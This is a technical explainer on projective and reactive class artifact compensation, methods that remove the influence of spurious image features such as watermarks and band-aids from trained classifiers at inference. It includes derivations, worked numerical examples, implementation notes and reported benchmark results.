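# Projective and reactive class artifact compensation: suppressing image artifacts inside a trained classifier at inference

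## The problem and the two methods in outline

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) and reactive class artifact compensation (R-ClArC) correct a trained image classifier that bases its predictions partly on an artifact. An artifact is a feature of the image, such as a watermark or a band-aid, that correlates with a class in the training data but should not decide the prediction. Both methods leave the trained weights unchanged and modify the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an image. P-ClArC does this for every image, while R-ClArC does it only for images that meet a condition, for example that a detector has found the artifact.

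### How a classifier comes to rely on an artifact

Training adjusts a network's weights until its predictions match the labels of the training images as closely as possible. This procedure does not separate the object from the rest of the picture. Using a feature that appears mostly in one class lowers the training error, even if the feature has nothing to do with the class. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) also describe how networks tend to use the easiest cue to fit when several are available, and a watermark is easier to fit than the shape of an animal.

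*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020), which introduced P-ClArC, uses points in a plane to show how an artifact can change a classifier. Two classes differ only in their height, and a linear classifier learns a horizontal boundary between them. Shifting some points of one class to the right, as an artifact would, and retraining the classifier tilts the boundary. The new boundary still classifies every training point correctly, but horizontal position now affects the prediction, so a point of the other class far enough to the right would be misclassified.

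This is usually called "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was found in 1907 to be reading the examiner's body language. Other authors use the term "shortcuts", which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) defines as features that predict the label in training but not when conditions change at deployment.

One of the best documented cases comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Many of its "carton" photographs carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how a freely distributed version of VGG-16, a standard image network, uses that watermark to predict "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped random strings of seven characters onto 998 ImageNet pictures and checked which class scores in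 20 pretrained networks distinguished the stamped pictures from the originals. Nearly all the networks had such classes, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and GoogLeNet had the most, with 285 of the 1,000. Text is a legitimate clue for the classes most sensitive to Latin letters, such as "web site" and "book jacket", but not for those most sensitive to Chinese characters. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that adding the watermark to ImageNet pictures reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

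The standard medical example is the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which pools photographs of skin lesions from many groups. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) recounts that one contributing study, of moles in children, placed large coloured patches next to healthy lesions. As a result, in the version of the archive that Rieger, Singh and colleagues used in *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), coloured patches or band-aids appear in about half of the benign images and in none of the cancerous ones. Their network learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign, so a patient with a band-aid beside a melanoma could be wrongly told that the lesion is benign.

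The third case is subtler because the artifact appears at every age and only its size indicates the child's age. Radiologists put a lead letter "L" next to a hand to mark the side of the body. In a public dataset for estimating children's bone age from X-rays, all hands are scaled to a similar size, so the letter appears larger beside a small child's hand. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) found in *Reveal to Revise* that networks trained on these images used the "L" markings, whose relative size allows an estimate of age without using the bones.

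### Why ordinary test accuracy hides it

Developers normally test a classifier on images held back from the same collection. Those images contain the same artifact in the same class, so a classifier that relies on it scores well. The ISIC data contain no images of the harmful case, a cancerous lesion beside a coloured patch, so no test set drawn from them can reveal the error. Similarly, many horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, an older image recognition competition, carried a copyright tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither organisers nor participants noticed the tags for many years.

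A controlled experiment in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) shows how much a classifier's accuracy can depend on an artifact. The networks had to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark as the artifact. In the extreme case, the network learned only the watermark. It classified every watermarked test image correctly but only 50% of the clean ones, because it called every image without a watermark a horse.

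The damage an artifact does varies a lot, and its presence in the data does not prove that a given network uses it. Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the handwritten digits of one class and trained a series of small networks, varying which class was coloured. All of the networks reached about 99% accuracy on a test set with the same colouring. When they coloured every test digit, some networks lost little accuracy and others dropped to about 10%, which is what a network gets if it always names the same digit.

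The evidence on skin lesions is similarly mixed. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that classified benign images at random once the patches were removed. Rieger and colleagues compared a network trained on all images with one trained only on images without patches. The two scored almost the same on patch-free test images, at 0.87 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 means that every cancerous image ranks above every benign one. The network trained on all images had learned both the artifact and how to recognise lesions.

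Accuracy on an ordinary test set can even be higher before a correction than after it. The 2021 experiment also included a network that its developers had corrected with human feedback. The uncorrected model (the trained classifier before any compensation, which papers call "vanilla") was more accurate than the corrected one when the patches were present, but less accurate when they were absent. Anders and colleagues therefore expect measured accuracy to fall when a correction works, since the correction removes a clue that was helping on the test set. For this reason, researchers also use a poisoned test set, in which they add the artifact to every image. In one example from Pahde and colleagues, who inserted a line of text into images of one class of skin lesion, an uncorrected VGG-16 scored 86.9% on the original test set and 19.1% on the poisoned one.

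### Activations, directions and heatmaps

A neural network processes an image in a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. Choosing a hidden layer divides the network into two parts. The feature extractor consists of every layer up to and including the chosen one, and it turns an image x into a list of numbers a(x), called the image's activations. The model head consists of the remaining layers, and it turns the activations into a prediction. Altering a(x) before it reaches the head may change the prediction, even though the network's weights stay the same.

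A list of m numbers is also a point in a space with m dimensions, so a concept like "has a band-aid" can be handled mathematically. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed representing a concept as a direction in that space. To find the direction for "striped", they collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, compute the activations of both, and train a linear classifier to separate the two. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. They then measure whether a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". The method needs only examples of stripes, not a pixel-level description, and some of their experiments used as few as 30 pictures.

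When the concept is an artifact, the vector, scaled to length one, is an artifact direction. Using it assumes that the artifact shifts activations roughly along a straight line and that the estimated direction matches that line. The second assumption has caused more problems. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that the direction that best separates two groups of activations often differs from the direction in which the artifact moves them.

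Kim and colleagues used their vectors to test a network for a concept they already had in mind. Finding an unsuspected artifact takes a different tool, and the most common one in this literature is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the network's score for a class and works backwards. At each layer, it divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs according to how much they contributed, keeping the total constant, until every pixel has a share. The shares, plotted as colours, form a heatmap. If the bright area lies on the plaster and not on the mole, the network is relying on an artifact.

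Artifact relevance is the share of a heatmap's total attribution that falls on the artifact's pixels. For the uncorrected VGG-16 in *Reveal to Revise*, it was 45.5% for band-aids, 24.2% for rulers and 18.4% for the ink marks that doctors draw on skin. Attribution can also show a problem earlier than accuracy does. In the horse and zebra experiment, with a quarter of the images watermarked, accuracy differed by only 3.6% between the two test sets, but the watermark's average rank by attribution was already between second and third among twelve image regions.

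A million heatmaps are too many to inspect by hand, so Anders and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar ones, a procedure called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). A small, tight group often indicates an artifact, but some artifacts, such as the lead "L" in the bone-age images, don't form one. Pahde and colleagues found the "L" by inspecting what individual hidden features of the network responded to.

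### What P-ClArC and R-ClArC do

P-ClArC inserts one fixed step between the feature extractor and the model head. The user first estimates the artifact direction and a clean reference value, which is the mean activation of artifact-free images measured along that direction. For every image, the step then sets the activation along the artifact direction to the clean reference value and leaves it unchanged in all directions at right angles to it. Because this value is now the same for every image, the head can no longer use it to tell images with a band-aid from images without one.

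The step also alters images that never contained the artifact. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. Its example is a classifier that recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles in show-jumping photographs. Suppressing "hurdle" for every image also weakens "stripes", which the classifier needs to tell a zebra from a horse. An artifact direction that also carries information about legitimate features is entangled with them. R-ClArC therefore runs the network once without the projection and checks a condition, such as the predicted class or the presence of the artifact. If the condition holds, it repeats the later part of the computation with the projection applied. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction.

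Both methods are attractive largely for practical reasons. Neither needs retraining, which for a large model may cost too much or require training data that its present user does not have. Deleting all images with the artifact and training afresh would also discard any other useful information in them, and in the ISIC data that would mean losing about half of the benign examples. The labels are also easy to produce, because the ClArC methods need only a yes or no for each image. Several rival methods penalise a network for attending to the wrong pixels, which requires a mask of the artifact in each affected image. Rieger and colleagues produced such masks by cutting each image into segments and picking out those whose colour differed from skin, which works for bright patches but for few other artifacts. Because the ClArC methods need no masks, they can also handle artifacts that have no location,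 such as a change in the brightness of the whole picture.

P-ClArC requires someone to know that the artifact exists and to have sorted some images by whether they contain it. Delzer and Bender stress that such labels are rarely available in practice. Anders and colleagues also note that P-ClArC suppresses an artifact but does not make the network unlearn it. If the network never learned to recognise melanomas properly, suppressing its response to band-aids will not teach it to do so.

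### The ClArC family and its dates

Two related methods change the weights by training the network a little further. Augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC) adds the artifact to images of all classes, either in the pixels or in the activations, so that the artifact no longer helps predict the class. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2024) presented right reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC), which penalizes the network whenever a small step along the artifact direction would change the output.

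Anders and colleagues introduced both A-ClArC and P-ClArC in a December 2020 preprint, which was published in *Information Fusion* in 2022. Pahde and colleagues posted their paper on better artifact directions as a preprint in February 2022 and published it at ICLR in 2025, after others had already adopted its proposal. R-ClArC appeared in April 2024. Most of this work comes from one group of researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin.

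Delzer and Bender's April 2026 comparison is the closest to an independent test of the ClArC methods. It compares P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, but not R-ClArC, with three methods from other families on small datasets with very strong artifacts. Neither author helped invent the ClArC methods, but both work at the same Berlin university, and Bender co-authored counterfactual knowledge distillation, the competing method that performed best.

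## Projecting activations onto a clean reference value

P-ClArC takes the activations a of an image at the chosen layer and replaces them with

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

Here v is the artifact direction, scaled to length one, a is the image's activation, and z is the mean activation of clean images. The dot product vᵀa, found by multiplying v and a entry by entry and adding the results, is the position of a along v because v has length one. The clean reference value is vᵀz. The difference, vᵀ(a − z), is how far a lies from the clean reference value along v. Subtracting this multiple of v from a moves its position along v to the clean reference value.

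Take a layer with only two neurons, with v = (0.6, 0.8), z = (1, 2) and an image whose activations are a = (5, 6). The image's position along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. The clean reference value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the image lies 5.6 too far along v. Subtracting 5.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.36, 4.48) from (5, 6) leaves (1.64, 1.52), whose position along v is 2.2. The image's position along (−0.8, 0.6), the direction at right angles to v, stays at −0.4.

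Anders and colleagues write the formula as (I − v vᵀ)a + v vᵀz, where I is the identity matrix. This is the same formula with the terms reordered. Their methods section prints it correctly, but section 3.2 restates it with a minus sign in front of the last term. That version would move every image to −2.2 instead of 2.2, and the example would come out at (−1, −2).

The vector v must have length one. Users obtain v from the weights of a linear classifier or, as Pahde and colleagues recommend, from the difference between group means, and neither method ensures that length. The vector (3, 4) points the same way as (0.6, 0.8) but is five times as long, and using it would make the step 25 times too long. The sign of v makes no difference because v appears twice in the formula and the minus signs cancel. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues point v from artifact images to clean ones, while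 most other papers do the opposite. Swapping the two groups of images is still a serious mistake, because z then becomes the mean of the artifact images and the step adds the artifact to every image. A-ClArC does this on purpose during training.

Some papers write the same step as a shift, a + γ(x)v, whose strength γ(x) depends on the image. Comparing the two forms gives γ(x) = vᵀ(z − a), which is −5.6 in the example. For an image below the clean reference value, γ(x) is positive, so the step adds some of the artifact direction. Dreyer and colleagues found this in networks they had trained to associate a timestamp with "tench", a kind of fish. They measured accuracy on the 20 classes, such as "digital clock", whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp to the image. P-ClArC reduced this accuracy in VGG-16, as expected, but increased it in ResNet-18. The researchers attribute the increase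 to images with less than the average amount of the timestamp direction, which P-ClArC had moved towards the timestamp.

### The smallest change that reaches the reference value

Many changes to a would bring it to the clean reference value, and P-ClArC makes the smallest of them. Bareeva and colleagues derive the formula from this requirement for any number of artifacts. For a single artifact, the task is to find the h that minimises ½‖h − a‖², half the squared distance to the original activations, subject to the condition vᵀ(h − z) = 0. A Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard tool for minimising under a condition, combines the two in one function:

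L = ½‖h − a‖² + λ vᵀ(h − z)

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h − a + λv = 0, or h = a − λv, so the smallest change is along v. Substituting this h into the condition gives vᵀa − λvᵀv = vᵀz. Since vᵀv = 1, λ = vᵀ(a − z). Substituting this λ into h = a − λv gives the P-ClArC formula.

All points with position vᵀz along v form a flat surface perpendicular to v, and h(a) is the point on that surface closest to a. Only the position of z along v matters, so replacing z = (1, 2) with (3, 0.5) would not change h(a) in the example. When v comes from a linear classifier, the surface is parallel to that classifier's boundary between artifact and clean images, but it passes through the mean of the clean images.

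The projection cannot be reversed, because two images that differed only along v end up at the same point. The open-source library DetoxAI also offers a simpler correction that subtracts a fixed vector from every image. But this moves all images by the same amount, so an image with a band-aid stays as far from an image without one as before.

### Why the reference is not zero

Removing a direction by setting the position along it to zero can give the model head values it never received in training. In the example, this means subtracting 7.8v from a, which gives (0.32, −0.24). Many image networks apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU) after each layer, which replaces negative values with zero. The head of such a network never received −0.24 in training, so there is little reason to trust its output for a value like this. Zero would be the right reference only if the average position of clean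 images along v were zero, and here it is 2.2.

Using the clean mean makes negative values less likely but does not rule them out. With the same v and z, an image at (0, 6) moves to (−1.56, 3.92). The problem is smaller if the projection comes before the ReLU. For VGG-16, Pahde and colleagues report the best results in *Reveal to Revise* with the projection at module 21, 26 or 28 of the PyTorch version, depending on the artifact. All three are convolutions followed by a ReLU, so negative values are normal there. Once the ReLU sets these values to zero, the images no longer have exactly the same position along v. The information that the projection removed does not come back, because the ReLU receives only the projected values.

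### What the projection does to a decision boundary

Logistic regression, the simplest possible model head, shows how the step affects predictions. It computes a score wᵀa + b from a list of weights w and a number b, the bias, and converts the score into a probability. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Anders and colleagues insert h(a) in place of a and collect the terms, which gives another logistic regression with

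w′ = w − (wᵀv)v

b′ = b + (wᵀv)(vᵀz)

The new weights have no component along v, so the artifact direction does not affect the score. The bias now includes, as a constant, what this direction would contribute at the clean reference value.

If w = (2, 1) and b = −5, with v and z as before, then wᵀv = 2, so the new weights are (0.8, −0.6) and the new bias is −5 + 2 × 2.2 = −0.6. The score of the image at (5, 6) falls from 11 to −0.2, which changes its predicted class. An image at the clean mean (1, 2) keeps its score of −1.

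If the layer after the projection is fully connected, a user can make the same substitution there and store the correction in that layer's weights. For the network as a whole, Anders and colleagues justify the step by noting that networks like theirs are piecewise linear, meaning they compute a different linear function in each region of activation space. This argument is looser than the one for logistic regression because the projection can move an image into another region. The head then applies that region's linear function, which may weight the image's other features differently.

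The choice of z determines where the corrected boundary lies. In Anders and colleagues' example of points in a plane, the artifact tilts the trained boundary. After the projection, horizontal position no longer affects the classification, so the boundary is level again, at the height where the tilted boundary crosses the vertical line through z.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of z can matter. Suppose clean images of both classes lie around horizontal position 0, with class A at height 1 and class B at height 5. The artifact moves half of class A to position 4. The trained boundary has height 2.5 at position 0 and rises by 0.25 per unit to the right. If z is the mean of the clean class A images, the corrected boundary lies at height 2.5, closer to class A than to class B. If z is the mean of all class A images, at position 2, the boundary lies at height 3, midway between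 the classes.

Anders and colleagues mention the second option, the mean of all images, but use the clean mean because they want the output for clean images to stay the same. With the mean of all images as the reference, a clean image at height 2.7 would change from class B to class A. That mean also depends on how common the artifact is in the training data. The clean mean is therefore the safer default, and someone who wants a more central boundary can adjust the bias of the final layer separately.

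### The two assumptions

Bareeva and colleagues name two assumptions behind P-ClArC. The first is that adding the artifact to an image increases its activation along v. The second is that the network represents everything else in directions at right angles to v. If the second holds, clean images do not vary along v, so they all have the clean reference value.

Suppose both hold, and an image has activations c without the artifact and c + sv with it, where s is the strength of the artifact in that image. Projecting c + sv gives c for any s, so the projection removes the effect of a large band-aid as well as a small one. Projecting c also gives c, so the activations of clean images don't change.

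The first assumption fails when the artifact moves activations in a direction d other than v. The step then removes only the part of that movement along v. If the cosine of the angle between d and v is 0.9, about 44% of the movement's length remains, and if it is 0.6, 80% remains. The model head can still use this remainder to recognise the artifact. Clean images would be safe as long as the second assumption held, but a badly estimated v may well point partly towards a legitimate feature, and then both assumptions fail.

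When the second assumption fails, clean images vary along v for legitimate reasons, and the step erases that variation. The step moves each image along v by its distance from the clean reference value, so the average squared movement of the clean images equals the variance of their positions along v. A user can compute this variance before changing the network. If the clean images' standard deviation along v is small compared with the distance between the artifact group and the clean group, the step will hardly affect the clean images.

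This calculation has to include clean images of every class, but Anders et al. and Delzer and Bender compute z only from clean images of the class with the artifact. Under the second assumption, all clean images would have the same position along v, so the choice of class would not matter. If that assumption fails, the average position can differ between classes. Suppose clean horses have an average position of 2.2 and clean zebras one of 4. If z is computed from the horses, the step moves the average zebra by 1.8 towards the horses and removes any variation among the zebras along v.

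Delzer and Bender expect that the second assumption is most likely to fail with small datasets and strongly entangled features. Bareeva and colleagues found artifact directions that correlate strongly with legitimate ones.

### Several artifacts at once

Skin lesion images can contain band-aids, rulers and ink marks, each with its own direction. To suppress k artifacts, Bareeva and colleagues put their directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V and use

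h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

The derivation for k artifacts is the same as for one, but with k conditions. Here z is the mean activation of the images that contain none of the k artifacts. The more artifacts a user wants to suppress, the fewer such images there may be.

The entries of VᵀV are the dot products of the directions with each other. If the directions have length one and are at right angles, VᵀV is the identity matrix, and the formula subtracts each artifact's part separately. Otherwise, the inverse (VᵀV)⁻¹ corrects for their overlap and lengths, so the columns of V don't need to be normalized.

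Applying the single-artifact formula once per artifact, instead of using the matrix, gives the wrong result when the directions are correlated. For example, suppose v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an image's offset from the clean mean, a − z, is (3, 4, 5). Projecting along v₁ leaves (0, 4, 5). This has a component of 3.2 along v₂, so projecting along v₂ subtracts (1.92, 2.56, 0) and leaves (−1.92, 1.44, 5). The image is now at the reference value for the second artifact, but the second projection has given it an offset of −1.92 along v₁, so it is no longer at the reference value for the first.

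The joint formula gives (0, 0, 5). The offset's positions along the two directions are 3 and 5, and multiplying them by (VᵀV)⁻¹ gives 0 and 5. The formula therefore subtracts only 5v₂ = (3, 4, 0), because the image's position along v₁ came entirely from the overlap between v₁ and v₂. Subtracting both parts without the inverse would count this overlap twice and leave (−3, 0, 5).

Projecting along v₂ first happens to give the right answer for this image, since (3, 4, 0) is a multiple of v₂. For an offset of (4, 3, 5), both orders fail. Repeatedly cycling through the artifacts approaches the joint result, and in this example each further round reduces the remaining error to 36% of its previous value. The joint formula gives the same result in one step, so there is no reason to iterate.

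When two artifact directions are nearly parallel, the joint formula may remove a direction unrelated to either artifact. For example, if the directions for rulers and ink marks have a cosine of 0.99, the formula removes the whole plane they span, including the direction in which they differ. If the directions were estimated from limited data, that difference may be mostly chance. Using a single direction for both artifacts would be more sensible.

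The joint formula does not make the second assumption safer either. Bareeva and colleagues show this with points in three dimensions. Clean points of class 1 are centred at (0, 8, 0), those with a first artifact at (1, 8, 8) and those with a second artifact at (1, 1, 8). Class 2, which has no artifacts, is centred at (6, 1, 1). Before scaling, the directions from the clean class 1 points to the two artifact groups are (1, 0, 8) and (1, −7, 8). They differ only in the second coordinate, which is also one of the two in which the classes differ most. With z at the clean class 1 centre, the joint projection sets the second coordinate of every point to 8 and moves the centre of class 2 to about (5.8, 8, −0.7). In their experiment, the small network they had trained then misclassified many class 2 points.

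### Inserting the step as a layer

Anders and colleagues add the projection to the network as an extra layer. The user runs the labelled images through the network up to the chosen layer and computes v and z from the activations there. The new layer, which applies h, goes between the chosen layer and the next one. The user can also apply h directly to the pixels by putting the new layer before the network's first layer.

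Delzer and Bender note that some users may want to train the corrected network further, depending on the shape of the boundary it has learned. They should then freeze the layers before the projection. Otherwise those layers can learn to represent the artifact in a new direction, and the projection along the old v would no longer suppress it.

In PyTorch, the usual tool is a forward hook, a function that runs whenever a given layer has produced its output and can replace that output. Removing the hook restores the original network. DetoxAI, which is independent of the inventors' own code, implements the step in this way, and three details of its code are worth knowing:

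- The hook does not rescale v, so v must already have length one when the user passes it in.
- A setting called alpha multiplies the step. At 1 the projection is complete. At 0.5 every image moves only halfway, from 7.8 to 5 in the earlier example, and half of the difference between artifact images and clean ones remains available to the model head.
- The code computes the correction on a copy of the activations that PyTorch leaves out when it calculates gradients. Predictions are the same either way. A heatmap based on gradients, however, treats the correction as a constant and can still show the artifact as influential after the projection has removed its effect along v.

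The order of multiplication affects how much memory the projection needs. DetoxAI first computes v vᵀ, a square matrix with one row per activation. For the last convolution of VGG-16, which produces 100,352 activations for an image of standard size, that matrix would have about ten billion entries and take up about 40 gigabytes. Computing the single number vᵀ(a − z) first and then multiplying it by v gives the same result and needs only v and z.

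### Feature maps

A convolutional layer produces a grid of values, or feature map, for each of its channels. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, each with a 14 × 14 grid. The direction v can have one entry for each channel or one for each position in each channel, and both versions appear in published work.

Dreyer and colleagues use one entry per channel. They keep only the highest value in each feature map, wherever it occurs, so an image becomes a list of 512 numbers. Delzer and Bender presume this was done to reduce noise. In their own experiments, they tune whether to use the highest value or the average. DetoxAI uses one entry for each channel at each position. A comment in its code describes v as having one entry per channel, but the hook flattens all the feature maps into one list, so multiplication by a shorter v would fail.

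A direction that covers all positions suits an artifact that always appears in the same place, such as a border or a timestamp in the corner. If the artifact is a band-aid that can be anywhere, the direction averages over many locations and fits none of them well. The user also has to estimate 100,352 numbers instead of 512 from the same images. A direction over channels does not depend on location, but there are two non-equivalent ways to apply it to a full feature map.

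The projection can calculate a single shift for the image from its 512 pooled values and add it at every position. Adding a constant to a feature map raises its maximum and its average by that constant, so the pooled values then match the clean reference value exactly. The band-aid still stands out from the skin around it because both have moved by the same amount. Alternatively, each position can be projected separately, after which no position stands out along v. In that case, z must be an average over positions, because a z taken from the highest values would push every part of the image up to a level that clean images reach only at their peaks.

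The difference between the two matters less in some networks than in others. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 average each channel over all positions before their final linear layer. If the projection comes immediately before this averaging and z is also an average, both ways give the final layer the same input. VGG-16 passes a 7 × 7 grid to its fully connected layers, so these layers can still detect a band-aid by its contrast with the surrounding skin when the whole image gets a single shift.

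## Choosing the example images and the layer

Both v and z are estimates from example images, some with the artifact and some without. If the two sets differ in anything besides the artifact, v points partly towards that other difference, and the projection suppresses that difference too. The user also has to choose a layer, and the best one is hard to predict.

### Why both sets should come from one class

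An artifact goes with a class, so artifact images drawn from the whole dataset come mostly from that class, and clean images come mostly from the others. Suppose, as a simplification, that belonging to class B adds a vector c to an image's activations and that the artifact adds a vector d. If p₁ is the share of class B among the artifact images and p₀ its share among the clean ones, the difference between the two group means is

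d + (p₁ − p₀)c

In some of the datasets Delzer and Bender built, 98% of class B images have the artifact and 2% of class A images do. The classes are equally large, so p₁ is 0.98, p₀ is 0.02 and the difference is d + 0.96c, which includes nearly the whole difference between the classes. Projecting along it would make the means of the two sets coincide. Those sets are almost entirely class B images with the artifact and class A images without it, so the model head would have very little left to tell these two groups apart.

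If both sets come from the same class, p₁ equals p₀ and only d remains. This requires a class with images of both kinds, such as the benign lesions in the ISIC archive.

The direction can still capture features other than the artifact. In ImageNet's "stole" class, Anders and colleagues found a group of pictures that had rounded corners and all showed the same person in the same blue stole. When they projected at an early layer of VGG-16, the corners lost relevance. When they projected at a later layer, mainly the stole lost relevance, and the corners gained some.

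A similar problem arose with a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces and uses shirt collars as a sign of "male". The direction was computed from images of men with and without collars, but the men with collars also tended to have uncovered ears. After the projection, the network relied less on both collars and ears. Choosing clean examples that match the artifact images in other features, such as men with uncovered ears but no collar, should reduce this effect.

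Using a single class also has a drawback, because the artifact may shift activations differently in other classes. In the photographs of women with collars, which the correction was meant to help, the same projection did not reliably reduce the collar's relevance, and in one example increased it.

### Hand labels and generated pairs

Sorting images by eye is the most direct way to get examples, and Anders and colleagues chose both sets for the shirt collars by hand. The rarer the artifact, the more images someone has to check. If one image in 100 has it, finding 30 examples means looking through about 3,000 images.

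Some features also have no natural boundary between present and absent. In one of their datasets, Delzer and Bender put a watermark on every photograph and varied only its opacity. They divided the images at 50% opacity, so two nearly identical watermarks could get opposite labels. Someone sorting such images by hand could leave out the middle cases.

Bareeva and colleagues generated their examples instead, with 1,000 pairs for each artifact. One of their datasets, FunnyBirds, consists of computer-rendered birds, so they could render the same scene with and without a green box. For skin lesions, they took images without the artifact from the class it goes with, and pasted in artifacts cut from other photographs. Each pixel of the new image is

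m × (artifact image) + (1 − m) × (clean image)

where m is the value at that pixel of a heatmap that marks the artifact. The heatmaps came from a linear classifier trained to detect the artifact, so this method still needs some labelled images to start with.

Both images in a pair show the same lesion, so subtracting their activations cancels out the effects of the lesion's class, the skin colour and the lighting. For every artifact and network that Bareeva and colleagues compared, the difference between group means matched the artifact's effect on activations more closely with generated pairs than with images from the dataset.

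Pasting can also introduce an unwanted difference. The green box sometimes hides the bird's beak, and the missing beak changes the activations too. Bareeva and colleagues rely on averaging over many pairs to dilute this effect, which only helps if the box hides different parts in different pairs. If it hid the beak in every pair, the direction would still include the effect of the missing beak, however many pairs there were.

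The method also needs an artifact that someone can cut out. It suits watermarks, plasters and reflections, but not a feature such as a person's gender or the size of a cell.

### Finding examples with SpRAy

SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps, works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap hᵢ for every image of a class. It can show the relevance of pixels or of the activations in a hidden layer.
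2. Calculate the similarity of each pair of heatmaps, for example as sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Keep only the similarities between near neighbours and set the rest to zero.
3. Put the similarities in a matrix S and the sums of its rows on the diagonal of a matrix D. Compute the k eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per image, so every image now has k coordinates. If the heatmaps formed k groups with no similarity between them, all images in a group would have the same coordinates.
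4. Run a clustering algorithm on these coordinates, or plot them in two dimensions and draw around the clusters by hand. Two common programs for the plot are t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep similar images close together.
5. Look at the images and heatmaps in each cluster and decide whether they share an artifact. Every image in the cluster then gets the same label.

ImageNet has too many classes to inspect one by one, so Anders and colleagues scored each class by how well its clusters separate and inspected the highest-scoring classes first. "Laptop" scored highest because it contains a large cluster of nearly identical pictures.

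A high score does not prove there is an artifact. Of the 32 clusters in the class "swimming trunks", the two that contributed most to the score contained ordinary pictures of trunks. The third showed bare male upper bodies, which the network used to recognize the class.

A low separation score does not prove that a class has no artifact, either. In the experiment with coloured digits, one network often mistook coloured digits of other classes for an eight, the digit that had been coloured in training. Yet the score for the eights was close to zero, so SpRAy did not reveal the problem.

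### How accurate the SpRAy labels were

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five datasets for which they knew the true labels. They use the word "confounder" instead of "artifact" because some of the features, such as gender, are not artifacts in the ordinary sense:

- Squares: the brightness of a small square determines the class, and the artifact is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling: the network has to recognise smiling faces, and the artifact is the opacity of the watermark.
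- CelebA Blond: the network has to recognise blond hair, and the artifact is gender.
- Camelyon17: the network has to recognise cancer in tissue samples, and the artifact is a colour cast that depends on the hospital.
- Follicles: the network has to tell how mature an ovarian follicle is, and the artifact is its size.

Each of the first four has 1,000 images for training and validation and comes in two versions. In the symmetric version, the artifact appears in 2% of one class and 98% of the other, so there are two rare groups of ten images each. In the asymmetric version, it appears in half of one class and 2% of the other, which leaves one rare group of ten.

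For Squares, SpRAy mislabelled only about 10 of the 2,000 images in the two versions. It did much worse on watermark opacity. In the symmetric version, it assigned 30 non-smiling faces to the group with an opaque watermark, but only six of them (20%) belonged there, and it missed the other four that did. In the asymmetric version, Delzer and Bender got no usable labels.

SpRAy found no gender cluster in either version of CelebA Blond, where it often grouped the images by background colour instead. In the symmetric Camelyon17 data, a black bar across a few of the images stood out more than the colour cast the researchers were looking for.

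Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work, because automatic clustering almost never produced good groups. Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then drew the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know what the artifact was and how it was distributed could get the same results.

### How P-ClArC fared with these labels

Delzer and Bender then used the SpRAy labels for P-ClArC and trained each network a little further after inserting the projection, so their results show the combined effect of the projection and the extra training. They measured accuracy in each of the four groups formed by class and presence of the artifact. Average group accuracy is the mean of these four values, and worst group accuracy is the lowest.

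| Dataset | Lowest label accuracy in any group | Average group accuracy, before and after | Worst group accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 81.8% | 51.1% → 76.1% | 1.8% → 39.7% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 98.4% | 68.1% → 76.2% | 12.0% → 32.2% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 20.0% | 51.3% → 64.6% | 7.3% → 34.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 64.5% | 75.4% → 76.5% | 42.1% → 32.2% |
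| Follicles | 63.4% | 72.5% → 78.3% | 48.1% → 66.7% |

Average accuracy rose in all five cases, but on asymmetric Camelyon17 the worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.2%. With the true labels, it rose to 65.3%. Someone who checked only the average would have accepted a correction that lowered accuracy for the worst group.

Delzer and Bender were surprised that such inaccurate labels helped at all. A short calculation suggests why they can. Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the true mean activations of artifact and clean images. Suppose a share p of the images labelled as artifact images and a share q of those labelled clean have the right label, and that the errors are random. The difference between the labelled groups' means is then

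(p + q − 1)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The resulting difference is shorter than the true one but has the same direction, and P-ClArC rescales v to length one anyway. For the healthy tissue in asymmetric Camelyon17, p is 0.645 and q is 0.713. The difference therefore shrinks to 36% of its true length, so chance variation between images affects the direction more. The clean reference value also moves 29% of the way towards the artifact images.

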